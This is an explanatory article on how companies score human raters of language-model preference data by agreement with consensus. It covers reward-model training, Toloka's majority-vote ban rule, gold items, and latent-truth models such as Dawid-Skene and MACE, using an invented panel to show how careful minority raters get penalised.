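# Scoring Raters by Agreement with Consensus in Preference Annotation for Language Models

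## Preference labels, raters and the idea of consensus

Developers train language models partly on human judgements of quality. A paid rater reads a prompt and two responses, then picks the better response. That choice, sometimes with a note of how much better the response is, is a preference label. With enough preference labels, a developer can train a model to give more of the kind of answer that people choose. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

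Companies that collect preference labels often score raters by how often their labels match those of other raters or a reference answer. They can use this agreement score to decide whether a rater keeps the work. The practice assumes that careful people will mostly agree on one answer, so a person who keeps missing it is probably working badly. That assumption comes from simpler labelling jobs, such as marking which photographs contain a dog. How well it holds for preferences depends on where the labels come from and what developers do with them.

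### From one comparison to a trained model

In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert asked two chatbots of early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhyming couplets about a fish that finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. The other wrote looser verse about a fish with three seconds of memory, for whom every circuit feels new. Neither poem contains a mistake. When a task has a right answer, as a mathematics problem does, a program can check the response and the developer needs no rater. Developers use preferences when there is no right answer to check, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

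A rater sees the two poems side by side and marks a choice on a scale. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used eight points with no middle option, which forces the rater to lean one way. The buyer of the labels also writes instructions, and two raters with the same taste can give different labels because they read the instructions differently. OpenAI's instructions for its 2022 model InstructGPT were pages long and explained how to rank responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. Lambert notes that laboratories normally never release such documents.

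More than one rater may judge the same pair. The number of raters per pair, called the overlap, is usually small because another opinion on the same item costs as much as a first opinion on a new one. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) puts the common range at one to five raters per item. The paper is about data for testing models rather than training them, but the same budget pressure applies to both. In its simulations, a buyer who only wants to match the majority answer gains more from extra items than from extra raters, which may explain why buyers feel little need for more overlap. Capturing the full range of opinion often takes more than ten raters per item.

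Suppose that five raters judge the goldfish poems and three of them prefer the couplets. Developers usually simplify these judgments in two ways. They drop the strength of each preference, and according to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs marked only "chosen" and "rejected". If they take a majority vote, they also replace the five answers with one, and the couplets become the chosen response. A vote of five to none would have produced the same entry. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) says such a dataset typically contains the prompt, the candidate responses, the label and often a timestamp. None of these shows that two raters preferred the other poem.

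The stored labels then train a reward model. This is usually a language model that its developers have altered to produce a single number for a prompt and a response. The number, written r, is a score for how strongly raters would favour the response. To get from scores to choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

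Here r_A and r_B are the scores of responses A and B. The score has no natural unit or zero point, since only the difference between two scores enters the formula. The probability that A is preferred is 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.73 when A's score is higher by 1, and about 0.88 when it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices in the data by minimising the average of -log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

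The formula can represent a divided vote if the data contain one. If it were fitted only to the five goldfish labels, it would give the couplets a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.4. If it were fitted to the majority label alone, which records this near tie as a plain win, the fit would keep improving as the gap between the two scores widened, and only the other data and the limits of the model would keep the gap in check.

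Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how InstructGPT was trained in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers, and the developers trained a starting model on them. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt, and each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs for training the reward model. Finally, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which updates the language model on the same chosen and rejected pairs.

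After training on those rankings, an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters gave answers that raters preferred to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and his co-authors acknowledged that the model had mostly learned the preferences of their raters and researchers, not broader human values. To test how much this mattered, they trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of the raters and used them to predict the choices of the rest. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% for raters in the training group to 69.6% for the others. But all of these raters had passed the same screening, so the result doesn't show much about how well the models would predict the choices of people unlike them. The people who decide which raters to keep have some influence over which answers the finished model is trained to favor.

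### Why buyers check raters

Buyers still have good reason to check the labels. According to Lambert, a typical first contract for human data costs about half a million dollars, and the buyer throws away much of the early batches while the two sides work out what they want. Raters can produce bad labels without bad intentions. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) name exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes, and expect unmonitored raters to drift towards answering at random to save effort. Misunderstanding is another cause, which OpenAI tried to limit by training its InstructGPT raters and answering their questions in a shared chat room.

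Some raters cheat. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore describes an investigation by *Inc.* magazine into the labelling company Scale AI. According to internal documents, between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded a project for Google with "spam", including gibberish, false information and text from chatbots. A former manager recalled 800 spammers joining one team. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers. The project involved written work and was supposed to employ experts, so it is better evidence that raters have an incentive to cheat than of how often they cheat in simple comparisons.

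Chatbots have made cheating easier. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from paid crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model, usually because of a machine-like style or suspiciously fast work. A preference label has no style, so a rater who pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its verdict submits the same click as one who read them twice. The buyer can check only the timings and the pattern of answers.

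Even a small academic study can discard a considerable share of its data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* began with 972 judgements and discarded 151, nearly one in six, because response pairs were incomplete, participants had failed attention checks or their behaviour otherwise looked abnormal.

### Checking without an answer key

Buyers can check raters by mixing gold items, whose reference answers are fixed in advance, in with the ordinary ones. *Users as Annotators* (2025) counts gold items among the standard checks on preference data, but adds that a true label for a preference often does not exist, which limits the items that buyers can use. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for a gold item. Its answer should be highly certain, and it should look like the rest of the work. They used a reward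 model to find suitable pairs and tested them on paid participants. The gold items revealed how people were working better than the usual survey check, which tells respondents to tick a particular box.

A pair qualifies as a gold item only if nearly every attentive person would choose the same side. A rater's record on gold items therefore shows whether the rater is reading, but it shows much less about the rater's work on the goldfish poems.

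Buyers can instead have an expert judge a sample of the items again, but experts are expensive and have preferences too. Buyers can't judge an individual rater by the quality of the finished model, because developers mix labels from many raters and sources before training.

The alternative is to compare raters with each other, which costs almost nothing extra wherever the overlap is above one, because the buyer has already paid for a second opinion. The comparison is sound in principle because two people who both read the poems are responding to the same words, so their answers should match more often than chance. A person who clicks at random will match either of them only by chance. The idea of trusting matching answers is older than language models. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish collected image labels through an online game in which two players who could not communicate had to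 type the same word. A year later, economists formalized the approach as peer prediction, which rewards people according to how well their answers predict those of others.

Agreement between raters shows effort only if effort produced it. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that raters who all copy the same chatbot will also agree closely. They propose that the buyer of the labels collect the chatbot's answers too, and give credit only for agreement that those answers do not explain. After this correction, human answers in two datasets of subjective labels still matched one another more strongly than the chatbot's answers did, provided that the buyer had sampled the same model as the cheating raters. The correction does not help raters who disagree for good reasons.

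### What a low agreement score can mean

Careful raters often disagree, and did so on more than a fifth of comparisons in each of the three groups below. The screened raters for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group from the same vendors, who had not taken a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

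A simple model makes the difficulty exact. Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treat a rater as someone who judges some items with care and flips a coin on the others. Let e be the share of items that get real attention, and p the share of the whole population that prefers response A. The probability that the rater picks A is then

P(rater picks A) = e × p + (1 - e)/2

When 90% of people prefer response A, a fully careful rater picks it 90% of the time and a rater who flips a coin picks it half the time, so a modest number of such items is enough to distinguish them. When people are evenly divided, both raters pick A half the time, so no number of such items can distinguish them. Contested comparisons, where attentive raters disagree, are therefore poor tests of a rater's effort.

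The model also ignores the fact that a rater brings the same upbringing, training and taste to every item. It treats each careful answer as a fresh draw from the population, as though a different person answered each time. In practice, a rater whose outlook is common in the pool will match other raters repeatedly, while one whose outlook is rare will repeatedly differ from them, and a plain count of matches records each difference as a failure. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* describes the usual treatment of disagreement in RLHF in similar terms, as noise around one fixed preference.

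A low agreement score can therefore come from two groups of raters. The first includes spam raters, who answer at random or with a fixed answer without doing the task, and honest raters who hurry. The second is minority raters, who pay attention but whose judgements differ systematically from those of most of the pool. Agreement scores alone cannot separate these groups. The central questions about scoring raters by consensus are how often it removes minority raters along with the first group, and whether another check can tell them apart at a price buyers will pay.

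### An example panel

An invented panel of raters, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, will help distinguish the two cases.

Ten raters judge the same series of comparisons, choosing one of two responses each time, with no ties allowed. Eight raters belong to group A and two to group B. The groups might differ in country, profession or religion, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. The two groups prefer the same response on 70% of the items and opposite responses on the other 30%, the contested comparisons.

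Each rater reports their own group's preference 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the rater slips and reports the other response, independently of the other raters. All ten raters have the same slip rate, so the two members of group B are as careful as the other eight. The 90% rate is a generous assumption about how consistent people are. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they favoured the same response as before in only 68.0% of them.

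## How a rater's agreement score is computed and used

An agreement score compares a rater's answers with a reference. The reference can be the majority answer to each item, each other rater's answers in turn, or the fixed answers to a set of gold items. Buyers quote all of these scores as percentages, but the same rater can score quite differently depending on the reference.

### The basic scores

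The simplest score is the share of a rater's answers that match the majority:

M = (items on which the rater gave the majority answer) / (items the rater judged that have a majority answer)

The buyer has to decide whether a rater's own vote counts towards the majority, which matters a lot when few raters judge each item. Suppose three raters judge each comparison and one of them clicks at random. The other two agree 72.6% of the time, as the screened InstructGPT raters did. When they agree, the random rater matches them half the time. When they split, the random rater's own vote decides the majority, so it always matches. The random rater's expected score is therefore 0.726 × 0.5 + 0.274 = 0.64. If the buyer takes the majority from only the other two raters and skips the items on which they split, the expected score drops to 0.50.

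Mean pairwise agreement does without a majority. The buyer pairs the rater with each colleague, finds the share of their common items on which they gave the same answer, and averages these shares:

A_i = (1/(R - 1)) × Σ s_ik

Here R is the number of raters, s_ik is the share of matching answers between rater i and colleague k, and the sum runs over all colleagues. In the example panel, two members of the same group match on 82% of items, because they either both report the group's preference (0.9 × 0.9) or both slip (0.1 × 0.1). Members of different groups also match on 82% of the uncontested items. On the contested ones they match only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 18% of the time, so they match on 62.8% of items overall. Averaged over nine colleagues, a member of group A scores 0.78 and a member of group B scores 0.65. Group A's score is well below its members' 90% consistency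 because colleagues' slips also lower a rater's score.

A cut-off that suits one agreement formula may be too harsh or too lenient for another. Labelbox, which sells labelling software and the work of raters, says in *Inside the data factory* (2024) that agreement above 75% to 80% is generally good, though the level depends on the task. The screened InstructGPT raters agreed slightly less often than that.

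For gold items, the score is plain accuracy:

G = (gold items on which the rater gave the reference answer) / (gold items the rater answered)

These formulas give every match the same weight, unlike statistical models such as MACE, which estimate how far to trust each rater. They can also treat near misses as complete disagreement. According to Labelbox's documentation page *Quality analysis*, two answers to a single-choice question have an agreement of either 0% or 100%. If a buyer records an eight-point preference scale as a single-choice question, a rater who marks the couplets "slightly better" and a colleague who marks them "much better" have 0% agreement, even though both preferred the same poem.

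### How a consensus answer becomes a gold item

A gold item looks like an independent test, but how independent it is depends on where its reference answer came from.

Labelbox customers can designate a consensus winner as a benchmark, the company's term for a gold item. By default, the winner is the first set of answers entered for the item, but a reviewer can choose another set. If no reviewer does so and the customer promotes the item, everyone else is scored against one rater's answers. The software then shows two averages for each rater, one for agreement with benchmarks and one for agreement with other raters. When the benchmarks began as consensus winners, both averages measure agreement with other raters.

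According to Labelbox's article, one of the best ways to create a reference answer for preference tasks is to pick a winner by consensus and then have "highly trusted humans" verify it. This verification could remove the circularity if the reviewers judge each pair afresh and discard the contested ones. It would help much less if the reviewers had earned that trust through high agreement scores, because they would then tend to share the majority's taste.

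Other companies and tools also use agreement among raters to set reference answers. HumanSignal, which makes the Label Studio software, advises customers that the most effective way to establish reference answers is to make sure all raters agree on the trial examples. Potato, another labelling tool, can automatically promote an item to gold once at least three raters have judged it and enough of them agree. The buyer can require unanimity or accept a lower level, such as 80%.

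Even if a buyer requires three raters to agree, many contested comparisons can still become gold items. Suppose a buyer shows each comparison to three randomly chosen members of the example panel and promotes it to a gold item when all three agree. They will agree on 73% of the uncontested comparisons. They will also agree on 39% of the contested ones, mostly because the buyer often picks three members of group A. About 19% of the resulting gold items are contested, and nearly all of those have group A's preference as the reference answer. Members of group A then score about 0.90 on the gold items, and members of group B score about 0.75. If the gold items contained no contested comparisons, both groups would score 0.90.

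A patent titled *Automatic benchmarking of labeling tasks* includes a claim that covers choosing benchmark labels on which users with high measured performance agree and a second group of users do not. This is a sensible way to find items that separate good work from bad if the measure of performance is sound. But if the measure is agreement with the majority, raters who often disagree with the majority are counted as low performers, and contested comparisons can be mistaken for ideal test items.

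### Toloka's majority-vote rule

Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform, published one of the few exact descriptions of how an agreement score can cost a rater the work. Toloka's *Majority vote*, a help page last updated in July 2023, sets out a procedure that runs as follows:

1. The buyer chooses an overlap, such as five raters per task, and the number of matching answers that will count as a majority, such as three.
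2. The platform waits until all five raters have answered. If too few of the answers match, it leaves the task out and penalises nobody.
3. For each rater, the platform works out the percentage of answers that matched the majority. In Toloka's example settings, it uses up to 10 of the rater's responses.
4. Once a rater has at least three responses, the platform saves the percentage as a "skill". The buyer can use this number to decide who gets into other batches of work.
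5. If a rater with at least three responses has a percentage below 65%, the platform bans him or her from the project.

The majority in this procedure appears to include the rater's own vote, which slightly raises the scores of raters who click at random. A milder example on the same page blocks a rater for 30 days when the percentage falls below 40%. In both cases only the buyer can see the reason for the ban, so a careful rater whose taste differs from the majority's cannot find out that this difference led to the ban.

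Toloka recommends the rule to buyers who can't regularly create gold items, but warns that a majority can form for bad reasons. In its example, raters must pick at least three of twenty categories for a picture or report that the picture did not load. Careful raters choose so many different combinations that they rarely match exactly. Most tasks with a majority will therefore be those where everyone reported a missing picture, and some of those reports may come from raters who were rushing.

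The page also warns buyers not to use the rule for tasks without a correct answer, such as "Which image do you like best?" Choosing between two goldfish poems is the same kind of task. A choice between two responses still easily meets the rule's practical requirements, because it is one question with few options and almost always produces a majority. A buyer who ignored the warning would therefore see a normal-looking score.

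### The example panel under the 65% rule

The example panel shows what the rule would do to careful raters. Take group A's preference as the consensus. This is close to what a vote would produce, because if all ten raters vote on a contested item, group A's side wins outright about 97% of the time. A member of group A then matches the consensus on 90% of the items. A member of group B matches it on 90% of the uncontested items but only by slipping on the contested ones:

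0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

A random clicker scores 0.50. With 10 items, a rater needs at least seven matches to stay above 65%, so the chance of a ban is the chance of six matches or fewer. For a rater with expected score s, that is

P(ban) = Σ C(10, k) × s^k × (1 - s)^(10 - k), for k from 0 to 6

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 10 items match. The result is about 1% for a member of group A, 46% for a member of group B and 83% for a random clicker.

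The most lenient interpretation of the rule is a single check after 10 items. However, the platform can act from the third response, so an unlucky start may be enough to get a rater banned. It also uses recent responses, so a rater who passes one set of 10 faces the same risk on the next.

| Rater | Expected score | Banned by a single check after 10 items | Banned within 10 items, with a check after each item from the third | Banned within 50 items, with a check on each separate set of 10 |
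|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of group A | 0.90 | 1% | 9% | 6% |
| Member of group B | 0.66 | 46% | 66% | 95% |
| Random clicker | 0.50 | 83% | 91% | Over 99% |

A longer window helps only partly, because it estimates a rater's agreement with the majority more precisely without making agreement a better measure of the quality of their work. With one check after 100 items, the rule would catch almost every random clicker and almost never ban a member of group A, but it would still ban more than a third of group B. The outcome for group B also depends heavily on the mix of items. If contested comparisons made up 40% of the work rather than 30%, group B's expected score would fall to 0.58, and the same check would ban about nine in ten of its members.

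### Agreement with peers and agreement with staff

If a developer scores raters against reference answers written by its own staff, a rater can fail while agreeing with most of the other raters. For example, if the staff happen to share group B's outlook, the two members of group B score 0.90 and the eight members of group A score 0.66. Some developers want to score raters this way because they think raters should apply the developer's standard rather than their own. A buyer who reads "66% agreement" needs to know whose answers the raters were compared with.

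Between 2020 and 2023, developers were fairly open about these checks and used both kinds. DynaSent, a dataset of sentences labelled for positive or negative sentiment that appeared at the end of 2020, compared raters with their peers. Five raters each chose one of four labels for every sentence. After each batch of 3,000 to 5,000 sentences, DynaSent removed raters who disagreed with the majority more than 80% of the time and collected new labels for the sentences they had judged. This cut-off was very lenient, since a person choosing labels at random would disagree with the other raters about 75% of the time. In a second, stricter step, when a sentence ended up with more than five labels, DynaSent kept those from the raters with the highest agreement.

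The creators judged by intuition that the labels had improved substantially. They acknowledged that they did not know why the removed raters disagreed, and listed possible causes including inattention, poor reading comprehension and a genuinely different perspective. The removals did not harm the raters' standing on the platform. Nvidia has since used disagreement to discard individual ratings of model responses.

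When OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT in 2022, it had candidates flag sensitive text and rank model responses, then compared their answers with those of its researchers. It used soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on both tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 for written answers to delicate prompts. Candidates also said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively. The 75% cut-off is demanding for a preference task because OpenAI's own researchers had fallen just short of it when they compared summaries, though the screening items may have been clearer. Once the work began, OpenAI could rarely compare raters with one another because it gave most comparisons to a single rater to save money.

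Another OpenAI project from 2022, in which models wrote critiques of answers, shows how a developer can score raters against their peers without doubling labelling costs. The researchers generally gave 5% of the tasks to 10 raters each and occasionally checked how closely their rankings agreed. This requires 145 judgements per 100 tasks instead of 100, and each rater on a shared task can be compared with nine others.

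Meta's entrance tests for Llama 2, in 2023, were stricter. Candidates took four tests, two of which measured agreement with the company:

- One test had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 on the written examples.
- Another had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers. Meta first collected answers from its own team, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team's preferences on more than 26 questions.

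The other two tests covered language skills and writing responses. Suppose the questions had been two-way choices with the same mix of items as the example panel, and Meta's team had shared group A's preferences. About 81% of group A would have reached the passing score of 27 out of 31, compared with fewer than 1% of group B. The gap between the groups may have been smaller on the real test, since Meta could have chosen questions with clear answers.

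In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documents of six model families from five companies. He doubted whether Meta's tests covered the people who supplied preference labels as well as those who wrote example answers. He also found that, contrary to the general pattern, Anthropic did not filter workers on agreement for its early work on Claude in 2022. It mainly picked the most prolific workers from a crowdsourcing site, partly in the hope of getting more diverse data.

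Most of what Chalkidis could establish about how raters are selected came from documents published in 2022 and 2023, and later reports from the same companies contained little or nothing about it. He suggests several reasons besides commercial secrecy, including a shift of attention to reasoning and other new abilities and the growing use of feedback from models instead of people.

### Vendors in 2025 and 2026

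More recent information comes mainly from companies that sell labels or labelling software, so it is partly advertising. It shows that agreement scores are still in use, now alongside automated checks.

HumanSignal offers customers a dashboard with three numbers for each rater: agreement with everyone else on the project, accuracy on reference answers, and agreement with a model's predictions. Customers have also been able to pause a rater since March 2025 (Label Studio, 2025). The software can do this automatically when a rater's behaviour looks like a bot's, but the customer decides whether to pause someone for low agreement. Agreement with a model's predictions needs care with preference labels, because a rater who copies a chatbot's verdicts could score very well on it.

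Customers can also apply agreement to items rather than raters. HumanSignal's *Task agreement and how it is calculated* describes an agreement threshold that an item must reach before anyone can mark it complete. Asking more people usually resolves disagreement about a factual question, but for a contested comparison it may only add expense and leave raters split.

Vendors disagree about how to read low agreement. Label Studio tells buyers of preference data that a chance-corrected score below roughly 0.6 is a sign that raters understood the task differently, and that a model trained on such labels will learn noise. It recommends asking vendors for scores by task, since a batch average can hide a group of hard comparisons on which raters consistently disagreed. OpenTrain AI, by contrast, expects lower agreement on hard pairs and recommends tracking agreement by difficulty. It warns that forcing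 high agreement on ambiguous pairs will make raters converge on arbitrary conventions. The example panel supports OpenTrain AI's reading, since its two groups understand the task equally well.

Scale AI's public account, *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (June 2026), gives less weight to peers. It describes a system called Archie, in which AI agents check each piece of work against the project's rules and human experts handle the borderline cases. Scale AI tunes the agents on a set of ideal examples and requires them to match expert reviewers before it uses them. Other agents look for gibberish, unusual behaviour on the site and text that a language model probably wrote. Another model estimates how well each rater fits a project, based on background, skills and previous work, and the company uses this estimate to decide which projects to offer the rater.

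This approach could penalise minority raters less, because it judges effort by raters' behaviour rather than by their agreement with colleagues. But raters are still compared with ideal examples and expert reviewers, and they can disagree with those too. Scale AI reports that the laboratories it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. That figure shows that customers are satisfied, but not whether minority raters fare better.

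Toloka has moved in the same direction. Its *What is RLHF?* (2026), updated in November, advertises comparisons by experts in more than 90 fields with "built-in quality control". In its newer process, Toloka automatically matches experts to projects, uses software agents to detect fraud, and has a language model check work against the guidelines as the expert produces it.

The newer accounts are less precise than Toloka's help page of 2023. Scale AI gives no agreement threshold and does not say whether its estimate of fit includes agreement with other raters. Labelbox lists the factors in its "trust score" for expert raters, including past accuracy, consistency and the share of tasks completed, but does not publish their weights. Raters with high scores may get more critical work, and those with low scores may get extra training or closer supervision. Neither company says how many raters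 have lost work because of a score or how many of those raters were careful.

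## Statistical models that infer the true label and each rater's accuracy

A plain agreement score can penalize a rater for disagreeing with someone who clicks at random. Latent-truth models try to fix this. They assume that each item has one correct but unobserved label, and estimate that label and every rater's accuracy together from the answers alone. A rater then gains more from matching accurate raters than from matching careless ones.

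### The Dawid-Skene model

Most of these models descend from one for medical records, where several clinicians may write down different answers for the same patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's true answer is unavailable. The model makes three assumptions:

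- Each item i has one true label, T_i. A share π_t of all items has the true label t.
- Each rater j has a confusion matrix, which is a table of probabilities. The entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that the rater answers k when the true label is t.
- Once the true label is fixed, raters make their errors independently of one another.

For a choice between two responses, the confusion matrix has four entries. A rater who favors the response on the left, A, might pick it on 95% of the items where A is correct, but pick B on only 60% of the items where B is correct. The matrix shows this lean, which would be lost in a single accuracy percentage.

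The model's estimates depend largely on the assumption that raters' errors are independent. If they are, two accurate raters will seldom make the same mistake on the same item, so matching answers count as strong evidence of the true label.

Estimating the labels would be easy if the raters' accuracies were known, and the reverse is also true. The model's fitting method, expectation-maximisation (EM), alternates between the two problems. It starts from a guess at the labels, such as the majority answers, and then repeats two steps:

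1. Estimate the raters. For each rater and each true label t, find how often the rater gave each answer, counting every item in proportion to the current probability that its true label is t. The new π_t is the average of those probabilities over all items.
2. Estimate the labels. For each item, multiply the probabilities of the answers it received:

P(T_i = t) ∝ π_t × Π_j C_j(t, answer of rater j)

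The symbol ∝ means that the results for the different labels still need rescaling to add up to 1. Each round's estimates fit the answers at least as well as the last round's, and the process stops when the estimates no longer change much. It can stop at a local optimum instead of the best solution overall, and *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the final solution is hard to characterise in general.

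An invented table shows one round with three raters and five comparisons. Two assumptions keep the arithmetic short. Each rater has a single accuracy, whichever response is correct, and both responses are equally likely to be correct beforehand. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) calls the first simplification the one-coin model.

| Comparison | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Majority | Probability that A is correct, after one round |
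|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | 0.80 |
| 2 | A | B | A | A | 0.80 |
| 3 | B | B | A | B | 0.20 |
| 4 | B | A | B | B | 0.20 |
| 5 | A | B | B | B | 0.64 |

The majority answers are the first guess. Rater 1 matches them on four of the five comparisons, an accuracy of 0.8, and the other two raters each match on three, an accuracy of 0.6. On comparison 5, the chance of seeing the answers A, B, B is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128 if A is correct and 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.072 if B is correct. The probability that A is correct is therefore 0.128/0.200, or 0.64, so Rater 1's answer outweighs the other two. Using full confusion matrices also gives A, but with a probability of only 0.53.

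Rater 1 has that much influence only because they sided with the majority on the other four items. In the next round, the estimated accuracy of raters 2 and 3 falls to 0.47, and if the algorithm ran to the end, it would treat rater 1 as always right. A real estimate would need far more than five items.

### What the weights gain when there is a right answer

In the one-coin model with two equally common labels, the estimate of each label amounts to a weighted vote. If θ_j is the accuracy of rater j, the weight of that rater's vote is

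w_j = log(θ_j / (1 - θ_j))

This is a special case of a rule in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) that adds up the logarithms of the confusion-matrix probabilities. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. One who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so that rater's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

Weighting can help a lot. Suppose three raters err independently and have true accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A plain majority vote is right 79% of the time. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time because it always follows the best rater, whose weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two raters' combined weight of 0.81.

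The gains on real data are smaller but still useful. Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin (2024), in *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit*, tested several methods on datasets with known answers, using a toolkit they had run in production at Toloka. Compared with a majority vote, Dawid-Skene raised accuracy from 89.7% to 94.0% on matching products, from 93.2% to 96.0% on judging sentiment, and from 53.6% to 61.5% on judging relevance. It did slightly worse on rating adult content, with 74.8% against 76.3%. Ustalov and colleagues say that such methods assume "only one correct objective label per task", and they direct users with subjective tasks to methods for pairwise comparisons.

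### The example panel under one truth

The Dawid-Skene model has room for only one preference per item, but the two groups in the example panel prefer opposite responses on 30% of the items. When all ten raters judge every item, group A's preference becomes the inferred truth on almost every contested comparison. The estimated accuracies then settle near 0.90 for group A and 0.66 for group B, which give these weights:

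log(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 for a member of group A

log(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.66 for a member of group B

A group B vote therefore counts for less than a third of a group A vote, although the two raters are equally careful.

Group B would have lost the contested comparisons even in an unweighted vote, by eight to two. The weights change the result when few raters judge each item. Suppose a buyer who already has these estimates sends a contested comparison to one member of group A and two members of group B, and each reports their group's preference. An unweighted vote picks group B's response. The weighted vote picks group A's response, by 2.20 to 1.33, and under the model that response has a 70% probability of being correct. In a larger pool with the same mix, it would take four members of group B to outvote one member of group A.

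More data would not correct the estimate, just as a longer window did not fix Toloka's rule. The standard error on an accuracy of 0.66 falls from about 0.05 after 100 items to about 0.005 after 10,000, but the estimate stays 0.24 below the rate at which a group B rater reports his or her own preference. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions would not correct it either, because the model would assign an even higher probability to group A's answers on the contested items. A buyer could easily take the narrow error bars as proof that the two raters are careless.

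The model also cannot determine which group should be the standard. If the panel had five raters from each group, the model would fit the answers equally well with either group as the accurate one, and the result would depend on the starting guess or a few chance errors.

The answers do contain a sign that the members of group B are not simply careless. If they made independent errors and had an accuracy of 0.66, they would match each other on 55% of items, but they match on 82%. A buyer could see this by comparing pairs of raters, but not from the two accuracy estimates alone.

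In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found the same failure in a larger simulation. They created 150 raters, split 80% to 20% between two groups, and gave each of 500 items five answers. As the share of items that divided the groups rose, Dawid-Skene and MACE kept recovering the majority's answers but recovered fewer of the minority's. This nearly follows from the design, since one label per item cannot be right for two groups that disagree. The simulation does not show how often real groups of raters divide so cleanly.

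### MACE and spamming strategies

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a model aimed more directly at spam raters. On each item, rater j either knows the answer, with probability θ_j, or is spamming. A rater who knows the answer always gives the true label. A spamming rater ignores the item and draws an answer from a fixed personal distribution, ξ_j, which is the rater's spamming strategy. Someone who always clicks the first option has a strategy with all its weight there. The probability of a correct answer when the true label is t is

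P(correct) = θ_j + (1 - θ_j) × ξ_j(t)

The parameter θ_j is the rater's competence. The formula resembles the coin-flip model of effort that Liu and colleagues used for preference labels, but their model allows attentive raters to prefer different responses, while MACE assumes that anyone who tries gives the correct answer. Hovy and his co-authors acknowledged that this assumption "does not reflect the reality" of crowd work, but accepted it to focus the model on finding spam.

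The model detected spam well on tasks with correct answers, in tests on three sets of language questions that experts had also answered, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Its estimate of a rater's competence had a correlation of 0.90 or 0.91 with the share of questions the rater got right, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for the rater's average agreement with others. The inferred labels were slightly more accurate than a majority vote on two of the three sets and equally accurate on the third, where nearly everyone was right.

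If raters in the example panel guess at random when they spam, an accuracy of 0.90 corresponds to a competence of 0.80, and an accuracy of 0.66 to a competence of 0.32. A buyer would conclude that members of group B answer without looking at the item 68% of the time.

Hovy and colleagues advised weighting raters over discarding them. Removing the rater who agrees least always raises agreement among the rest, however good or bad their work is, so a buyer who starts removing raters has no clear point at which to stop. But a competence score is easy to turn into a cut-off. Potato's help page *MACE Annotator Competence Estimation* presents the score as a way to detect spam raters automatically. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested MACE and CrowdTruth as filters in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, and note that dataset builders have already used MACE to exclude people.

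### CrowdTruth and ambiguous items

A rater who happens to receive many ambiguous items will disagree with colleagues more often than one who receives clear ones. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, tried to separate the two causes of disagreement without assuming a hidden true label. Their score for a rater, the worker quality score, is a product:

worker quality = (agreement with the aggregate) × (agreement with other workers)

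Agreement with the aggregate compares the rater's answer to each item with the combined answers of everyone else. Agreement with other workers compares the rater with each of the others separately and averages the results. Both use cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. When two people each choose one of two responses, their similarity is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

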